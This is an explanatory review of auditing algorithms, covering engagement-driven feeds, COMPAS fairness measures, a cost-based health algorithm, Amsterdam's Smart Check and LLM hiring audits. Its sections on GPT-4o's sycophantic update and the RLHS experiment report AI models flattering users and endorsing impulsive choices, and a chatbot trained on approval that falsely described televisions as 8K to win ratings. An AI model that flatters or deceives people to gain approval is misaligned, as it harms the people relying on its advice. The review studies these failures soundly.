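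Engagement is sometimes a good proxy for welfare. The paper shows that maximising it is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Moreishness isn't always bad. A gripping documentary may be both harder to switch off and more worth watching, and in that case the best feed for the user includes some moreish content. Engagement can also be a poor proxy when users aren't acting on impulse, because a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching for longer than one short video that would have solved their problem.

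The model's simplifications matter for claims about a user's interest over years. In the model, using the platform never changes what the user likes, and she forms no habits. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that her deliberate side is right about her interest. Few people would object to that assumption for potato chips, but the disputes over Bob and Diana show that it needs a defence.

### Whether users can steer the algorithm

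A user who understood this might try to train the algorithm by refusing the content that tempts her. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculated how far ahead she would have to look for this to be worthwhile.

One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. The singer keeps her listening for twice as long, so a platform that maximises listening time plays the singer. If she accepts the singer's songs, she gets 8 each time. If she refuses the first one, she gets nothing for that recommendation, but the platform learns what sort of listener she is and plays calm music from then on. Over five recommendations, accepting gives her 5 × 8 = 40 and refusing gives her 4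 × 10 = 40, so refusing is better for her only if she is looking more than five recommendations ahead.

In general, her horizon has to exceed the value of the better content divided by the difference between the two values. If the singer's songs were worth 9.9, she would have to look more than 100 recommendations ahead. A user with a shorter horizon does best, by her own standards, to accept whatever the platform prefers. The formula applies to the hard case, where so many other listeners like the singer that mild reluctance from her won't change what the platform plays.

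A "not for me" button can shorten the horizon the listener needs. Suppose pressing it takes her 1 unit of effort. People who want the singer have no reason to press it, so the platform can tell from a press that she isn't one of them, and she no longer has to give up the singer's songs completely to show this. She can accept them almost half the time, because they hold her twice as long and at that rate the platform gains nothing from playing them. Her first step is then worth about 4 − 1 = 3 instead of 0, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

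Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm knows every type of user's strategy. Neither assumption holds for a teenager on a new video app. The result still gives an auditor something to check, namely how many deliberate refusals it takes to change a feed.

### Evidence from Twitter and ChatGPT

The theory shows that engagement and welfare can diverge. Twitter is a good place to measure whether they do on a real platform, because it offered users both a ranked feed and a chronological one.

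Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

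The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions the study measured. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because they thought pleasant feelings would bring users back.

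Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, so by the engagement measure they prefer it. But when Milli and colleagues asked users, they did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked for them. The study also found more anger in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Participants' choice of accounts could not explain this difference, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order.

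The participants were crowd-workers who used Chrome and visited Twitter at least a few times a week. They answered questions about individual tweets minutes after the extension had collected them. The study shows a gap between engagement and what people say they want, but it didn't measure whether anyone's life went worse over the following year.

Asking people what they like isn't a safe substitute, as OpenAI discovered. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered and agreed with users at the expense of good advice, endorsing their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that May.

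According to OpenAI, the update did well in its standard automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the good results, which it later called the wrong decision. It partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that was limiting flattery.

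This is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own product, and outsiders can't rerun the training to check it. But the failure fits the theory closely. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then treated their approval as evidence that the model was good, so the live comparison was a poor way to detect the problem.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, ran an experiment that measured approval and benefit separately. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a chatbot to produce answers that people rate highly. A person who rates advice as soon as she gets it is rating her prediction of how things will turn out, which the chatbot has just influenced. The chatbot can therefore get a better rating by giving better advice or by making her more optimistic.

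In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers who were shopping for products such as televisions. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the feature she needed scored −1. If the purchase met her need, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by what she had paid, so a customer who paid $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67. Another language model played the customers and rated the conversations.

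When Liang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-2-7b, on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the customers' scores fell. By the end, satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the customers' average score was −0.71. Only failed purchases score below zero, and the lowest possible score is −1, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that didn't meet their need. In one conversation, the chatbot wrongly described two televisions as having 8K resolution.

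The researchers then changed only the timing of the rating, so that it came after a simulator had shown whether the purchased product did what the customer wanted. Satisfaction at the end of training was lower, at 0.41, but the customers' average score rose to +0.18. The chatbot could no longer gain from raising false hopes, because the simulated outcome didn't depend on what it had told the customer. A weaker simulator still raised the average score to +0.12.

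A study with 200 human participants tested the chatbots, this time built on Llama-3-8b. Straight after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight, so a company that surveyed its customers at the end of each chat would have seen no meaningful difference. Once people knew whether their purchase met the requirement, they rated the first chatbot 2.65 and the second 3.71. The study measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product, and the rate was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

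The researchers assigned the participants' requirements and had them choose from ready-made exchanges with the chatbot. The "hindsight" came within minutes and settled a simple question of fact. The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide bad advice about televisions, but much weaker evidence about advice on marriage or careers, where the outcome takes years and people may disagree about whether it was good.

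### Is training on approval short-sighted?

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) extend the complaint to chatbots in general. They argue that developers train chatbots on what users prefer in the moment and neglect how repeated use affects those users. They review possible long-run harms to people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of self. They report no new experiment, and the evidence for their claims varies a good deal.

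The best-supported claims in Denton and colleagues' review are about skills. They cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise, and research showing that students can learn less when they use AI without careful guidance. They also cite experiments in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to accept their share of responsibility for a quarrel or to repair the relationship. These findings apply to particular groups and tools, and other studies in the review found that well-designed tutoring software improved learning and that AI companions reduced loneliness for some users.

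The claims about society are mostly conjecture, and are often worded that way. Researchers "speculate" that people who get instant answers may contribute less to shared knowledge, and "caution" that chatbots could change how communities remember their past. Denton and colleagues cite no study showing that users' emotional expression flattens as they adapt to an agreeable chatbot, or that private comfort from AI is weakening public grief and solidarity.

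The causal link in the title is also unproven. A doctor who lets software read scans may lose practice at reading them no matter how developers trained the software, so a loss of skill doesn't by itself show that training on approval caused it. Denton and colleagues say that such training is not the only cause, and that long-run outcomes are hard to trace to particular model behaviours. They have shown that current training gives developers little information about these outcomes, good or bad. The experiment with televisions directly supports that narrower claim.

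They also warn that retention, or whether users come back, is a proxy with the same weakness as clicks. Recommender companies noticed years ago that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests, and many switched to longer-run measures such as retention. But someone may come back every day because she can't stop.

### What each remedy takes on trust

The most obvious remedy is to ask users. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a way to do this with relatively few answers. The platform surveys people after sessions of different lengths and checks whether the longest sessions are the more satisfying ones. In their model, satisfaction eventually rises with length if interest tends to outlast impulse (q greater than p) and eventually falls if impulse tends to outlast interest. The platform can therefore use the survey to judge whether to trust its engagement figures for that kind of content. It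 could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. The user in the worked example wanted ten items, so she would be happy with a session of 11 but not with one of 19. But a platform shouldn't simply minimise unwanted time, since it could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away.

Using surveys to measure welfare assumes that people's answers track their long-run interest, as did OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings. Morewedge and colleagues want platforms to combine answers with behaviour, because people often know which of two things they prefer without knowing why. Ranking content by people's answers can also have side effects. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed was less angry and hostile, but it may also have shown people more opinions they already agreed with.

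Deliberate signals, such as a "not for me" button, avoid some of this because a user has a reason to be honest about her own feed. They depend on her knowing what she wants and looking far enough ahead to bother pressing the button, and on the platform acting on the signal even when that reduces engagement. An outsider can test whether the platform does so by pressing the button and measuring how the feed changes.

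Simulated hindsight relies less on the user and more on the simulator. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from cutting a simulation short shrinks by a constant factor with each further step. For someone who cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present, that factor is close to one, so the simulation must run for a long time. The person judging the outcome may also have changed by then, perhaps because of the advice, in which case her approval has the same flaw as Bob's after his conversion to conspiracy theories.

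The savings assistant would be a hard case for this method. Its developers could show each customer a simulated balance at 65 before asking her to rate the advice. If the simulator assumed that shares return 8% a year rather than 5%, it would show her about $72,000 in the bank's own fund instead of $30,600, and she might well be delighted. She would have no reason to complain unless it also showed her that the index fund would have reached about $95,000 on the same assumption.

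## Bias in the records of deployed systems, and why fairness measures conflict

It seems easier to test whether a system treats groups alike than whether it serves a person's long-run interest. Courts, hospitals and city governments keep records of whom an algorithm flagged and what happened next, so an auditor can compare groups without waiting decades for results. But two auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same records if they make different comparisons. This happened with COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime.

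### The COMPAS dispute

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. Officials there used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Reporters matched the scores to later criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

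| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, score 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, score 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica calculated the false positive rate, which is the share of defendants with a high score among those who did not reoffend. It was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share with a low score among those who did reoffend, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because it overestimated the risk of Black defendants more often and underestimated the risk of white defendants more often.

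The program's vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), calculated the share of people with high scores who reoffended, known as the positive predictive value. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a high score meant nearly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company objects that ProPublica's error rates did not account for how often each group reoffends.

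Both sides calculated correctly. A Black defendant who is not going to reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, because it is his chance of being wrongly labelled high risk. A judge looking at a high score needs the predictive value, which is the share of people with high scores who go on to reoffend.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that a mistake over cutoff dates in ProPublica's data raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

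The records show arrests rather than crimes, a problem that correcting the dates cannot fix. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in "reoffending" between the groups comes from policing. ProPublica's figures and the vendor's both have this weakness.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' measures are tied together. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. Then, for any group and any yes-or-no prediction:

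FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group 50% reoffend, and in the other 20% do.

- In the group with the 50% base rate, 500 people reoffend and the program flags 400 of them. Those 400 are four-fifths of everyone it flags, so it also flags 100 people who do not reoffend. That is 100 out of 500, a false positive rate of 20%.
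- In the group with the 20% base rate, 200 people reoffend and the program flags 160 of them, along with 40 people who do not reoffend. That is 40 out of 800, or 5%.

The program catches 80% of reoffenders in each group, and 80% of its flags are correct in each, yet people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. A designer can remove that difference only by creating another. If she raises the second group's false positive rate to 20% and still catches 80% of its reoffenders, the program will flag 160 people there wrongly and 160 rightly, so 50% of its flags will be correct in that group, compared with 80% in the first. If she instead lowers the first group's false positive rate to 5% and keeps 80% of its flags correct, the program can flag only 125 people there and will miss 400 of the 500 who reoffend.

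In the Broward County records, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. ProPublica also published a predictive value (0.61) and a false negative rate (37%) for all defendants together. If COMPAS had achieved those figures in both groups, the identity would still give false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. Most of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore have remained even if the program had been fair by the vendor's measure. The gap alone can't show that the program was badly built, though this doesn't make the gap acceptable.

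Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, who later modelled "moreish" content, had already proved a companion theorem for scores that give a probability. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
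- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves that a score can meet calibration and both balance conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people who reoffend, and y the average score of people who don't. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. As p rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, unless both are zero. Two different base rates can therefore satisfy the equation only if x is 1 and y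 is 0, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates are equal, a score can meet the conditions and still be useless, for example if a program gives everyone the average. Neither result depends on software, so a judge who sorted defendants by instinct would face the same conflict.

### Replies to the impossibility results

Accepting approximate equality does not generally remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. How much this matters depends on the case. With base rates of 22% and 20% and the same PPV and FNR as before, the false positive rates would be 5.6% and 5%, and few people would complain. Better prediction also helps, since raising the PPV in the original example from 0.8 to 0.95 would lower the false positive rates from 20% and 5% to about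 4% and 1%. COMPAS had neither advantage, as the base rates were 12 points apart and about four in ten of the people with high scores did not reoffend.

Another reply is to choose the measure according to the harm at stake. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives a minimum term to everyone with a low score and a maximum term to everyone with a high one. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the gap between the two terms multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With terms of one and three years and ProPublica's rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants who would not. For a rule like this, it makes sense to compare false positive rates. When a program uses risk scores to offer support, false negatives matter more, because the main harm is overlooking someone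 who needed help.

This is good advice, but it won't settle a case in which different people suffer different harms. Releasing someone who goes on to commit a robbery is a false negative, and it harms the victim. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and 15 or more times as costly as a false positive. A defendant and a shopkeeper could both follow the advice and choose different measures.

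A third option is to change the decision instead of the score. In Chouldechova's sentencing rule, the harm depends on both the error rates and the difference between the sentences. If a high score added three months to a sentence rather than two years, the sentencing gap between innocent Black and white defendants would shrink from five months to under three weeks. The court would also give up whatever protection the longer sentences provided. Of the three options, this one depends least on agreement about the right measure, since smaller consequences make every kind of error less harmful to the people the program flags.

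### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Choosing the right comparison doesn't help if the records contain the wrong outcome. American hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra care, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. Outsiders can rarely examine these algorithms, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) had unusually complete data on one. The study used the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, the data that went into those scores, and the patients' later diagnoses, test results and costs.

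The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and it asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The algorithm did not use race, but at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same score.

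The bias arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, using cost as a proxy for need. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for this gap, such as difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. An auditor would have found the bias by checking the scores against illness, but not by checking them against costs.

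The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is an estimate of how far the algorithm was from treating equally sick people equally. The simulation used information about patients' health that no algorithm would have in advance.

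They then tested a remedy that a developer could use. They trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm trained to predict chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the algorithm trained to predict total cost.

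Having doctors make the final decision did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while enrolling those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy and may have a similar flaw, because someone who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses. The test results make it unlikely that this flaw created the main finding. If anything, missing diagnoses would hide some of the illness among Black patients. The study is strong evidence of group bias in who was offered help, but it didn't measure how much the help improved anyone's health. The hospitals assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most.

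### Outcomes that nobody observes

Obermeyer and colleagues could see what happened to patients whether or not the algorithm had selected them, but auditors often can't. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends to her, and an employer learns how well someone does a job only if it hires him. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects courts, since a defendant in jail has little opportunity to be arrested again. If a program gives him a high score and a judge therefore detains him, he may appear in the records as a false positive even though the detention prevented a crime.

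One way to correct for this is to give more weight to the records of people from groups that the decision-maker seldom accepted. Suppose 500 salaried employees and 500 freelancers apply for loans. The bank approves 400 of the employees and 100 of the freelancers, and 20 borrowers in each group default. The records contain 40 defaults among 500 borrowers, or 8%. But each approved employee represents 1.25 applicants and each approved freelancer represents five, so the estimate for all 1,000 applicants is 20 × 1.25 + 20 × 5 = 125 defaults, or 12.5%.

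This method assumes that, among applicants with similar records, those the bank refused would have repaid as often as those it accepted. The assumption is plausible if the bank decided by a formula and the auditor has all of its inputs. It fails if loan officers met the freelancers and turned away the ones who seemed evasive. If 40% of the refused freelancers would have defaulted, the true figure for all applicants would be 20.5%, and the auditor could not detect the error from the bank's records. The method also cannot be used if the bank never lends to freelancers.

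A bank can make the assumption true by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. It will lose money on some of those loans, but it will learn how often such applicants repay. Courts can't do this as easily, because releasing a random sample of defendants whom judges thought dangerous would put the public at risk.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In most of these cases, the developers did little to prevent bias or didn't know it was there, but Amsterdam set out to prevent it. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a program to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes the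 program's history, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the statistical work.

The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The city sought advice from the consulting firm Deloitte, its own data protection officer and a council that included benefit recipients. The council wanted the project stopped, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

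The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so they covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged about 7% of the wider population of benefit recipients.

Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much the verdict depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
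|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among people it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of these measures make the model look biased against non-Dutch applicants, and the last makes it look biased against Dutch ones. The city chose to compare the share of everyone in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice reasonably matched the measure to the harm, since investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home.

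In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and staff checked the results without any consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also examined its human caseworkers, which few developers do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women more often than men.

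To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data. They gave less weight to applications that had deserved investigation if the applicant had a non-Western nationality, and more if the applicant had a Western one. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This made the model less likely to associate the characteristics of non-Western applicants with errors. In tests, the difference between nationalities almost disappeared, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents, whom the model already flagged wrongly more often, and everyone else.

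In the summer of 2023, the city then piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation.

Lighthouse Reports could explain only some of this. The cutoff for flagging someone was probably too low, because problem cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. The city could have fixed that by raising the cutoff. The reversal is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, since a few months of applications contain a limited number of errors. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, chance could produce that 22% relative difference. Smart Check had passed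 the city's chosen test on one set of applicants, but the result did not hold for the next. If the city can't tell whether bias or chance caused the change, it can't promise that the system is reliably unbiased.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed so much bias. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted another twelve months to improve the model, but he accepted that the city could not say definitely that it wasn't discriminating. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

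Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told Guo and Geiger that this was also a decision, and that it left the existing bias in place. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought it had chosen the wrong task from the start. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. If that program made a mistake, someone would usually get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

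The journalists had more access than most auditors get, but they still depended on the city. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and sent back totals. The city couldn't reproduce some of its earlier figures exactly, but Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. The results mostly matched the city's internal reports, which were unflattering.

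### Equal approvals and later credit scores

The measures in these disputes all describe a single round of decisions. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed that equalising loan approval rates between groups can lower the later credit scores of the group it was meant to help, because borrowers who default end up with worse credit than before.

Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower then gains on average only if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Suppose also that, in a group of 100 applicants, 10 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 70 have a 50% chance. A loan would change their scores by an average of +52.5, +7.5 and −37.5 points respectively.

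A lender that needs an 80% chance of repayment to make a profit will approve only the 10 safest applicants. Suppose it approves 70% of applicants in another, richer group, and a new rule requires equal approval rates. What happens to the poorer group depends on the rate the lender chooses for both:

| Approvals in the poorer group | Average change in the group's credit scores |
|---|---|
| 10% (no fairness rule) | +5.25 |
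| 30% | +6.75 |
| 70% | −8.25 |

At 30%, the rule helps because the lender now approves people it had refused as unprofitable, and the loans improve their credit. At 70%, it also lends to 40 people who are as likely to default as to repay. An auditor who compared approval rates that year would find no group bias at either level, but at 70% the group would be worse off the next time its members applied for credit.

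A credit score is only a proxy for how someone's life is going. A borrower who uses a loan to buy a car may get a better job as a result, even if she later misses payments. The estimated chances of repayment may also be wrong for the people at the bottom of the lender's ranking, because it has rarely lent to them and so has few records of how they repay. If their true chance of repaying is 70% and not 50%, approving 70% of the group would raise its average score by 9.75 points instead of lowering it by 8.25.

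## Tests that change only a name or a group

The disputes over COMPAS and Smart Check arose partly because the groups in the records differed in more than race or nationality. An auditor can avoid that problem by running a paired test with invented applicants. She writes one job application, copies it under a different name, sends both and compares the answers. Because only the name differs, base rates can't explain a difference between the answers, and she doesn't need to know how well either person would have done the job. Economists used paired tests on human employers long before anyone tried them on software.

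### From employers to language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) based their audit of language models, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, on two field experiments. In the first, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up CVs under distinctively White or distinctively Black names. Employers called back about 9.7% of the White-named applicants and 6.5% of the Black-named ones. The gap persisted when the researchers improved the CVs, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). In the second, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found that employers still favoured White names.

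Gao and colleagues had fourteen language models screen job applicants. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Each model received one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether that person should get a phone interview.

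Most pairs received the same answer for both applicants, and these pairs don't affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers for 1,396 pairs. It answered yes for only the White-named applicant in 953 of them and for only the Black-named applicant in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 by the total number of pairs gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

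None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though with fourteen models tested, two of those results are weak enough to be chance. In a similar test of gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten later models favoured women, and two showed no clear gap. In the table, which gives some of the results, a positive number favours White or male names, and "n.s." means the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

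| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Black–White pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) | 7.4% |
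| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

These gaps are hard to compare with those of human employers. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for about 92% of White-named applicants and 90% of Black-named ones, a ratio of 0.98. In Boston and Chicago, employers called back so few people that a gap of about three points produced a ratio of 0.67, well below the four-fifths guideline.

Gao and colleagues also report that the race and gender gaps rise and fall together across models. The correlation in their published figures is about 0.31, but this is entirely due to one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Without it, the correlation is about −0.07.

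### What the change of direction implies

A developer who tested only for a disadvantage to Black applicants would have cleared Llama-3.1-8B, although its gap in favor of Black applicants is larger than GPT-3.5-turbo's gap against them. To support a claim that bias has been removed, and not just bias against one group, a test has to check for gaps in both directions.

The results for one model also don't carry over to related models. The same company released Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B four months apart, and only one shows a clear race gap.

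Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models with human values first pushed the gap past zero and later brought it back. This is plausible but untested, since they compared finished models and didn't vary the training. Testing the claim of a reversal between generations would also require more old models, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only one in the audit from before 2024.

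Names can influence a model's answers even when the average gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 7.4% of pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences favoured each race about equally often. Even if the errors balance overall, a rejected applicant might have got an interview under another name.

Some of those differences are probably noise. Testers usually set a model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero to make its answers repeatable, but this doesn't always work. In one part of Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, models gave different scores to word-for-word identical applications in 17% of pairs. An auditor who wants to know how often a name changes an individual's outcome should therefore send some applications twice under the same name and subtract the differences that appear there.

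### How the order of candidates distorts the result

Gao and colleagues showed models one applicant at a time. When a tester asks a model to choose between two applicants, their order could also affect the result.

Suppose a model always picks whichever applicant is listed first. If a tester compares two equally good applicants, Claire and Keisha, 300 times and always lists Claire first, the model will pick Claire all 300 times. It will look extremely biased, although the names had no effect on its choices.

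Order can also hide a real preference. Suppose another model picks Claire 90% of the time when she comes first and 30% of the time when she comes second. If the tester lists Claire first in 100 comparisons and Keisha first in 200, it picks Claire in 90 + 60 = 150 of the 300, and the model looks fair.

The remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results. The model that always picks the first applicant then chooses Claire 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other. Its average is 50%, which correctly shows no preference between the names. The other model chooses Claire 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, and its average of 60% reveals the hidden preference. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used this method. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) showed each pair only once and balanced the order across pairs,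 which requires half as many comparisons.

Swapping the applicants' order can't reveal a preference that position completely overrides. A model that always picks the first applicant will pick Claire 50% of the time, even if it would give her a higher mark when rating the two separately.

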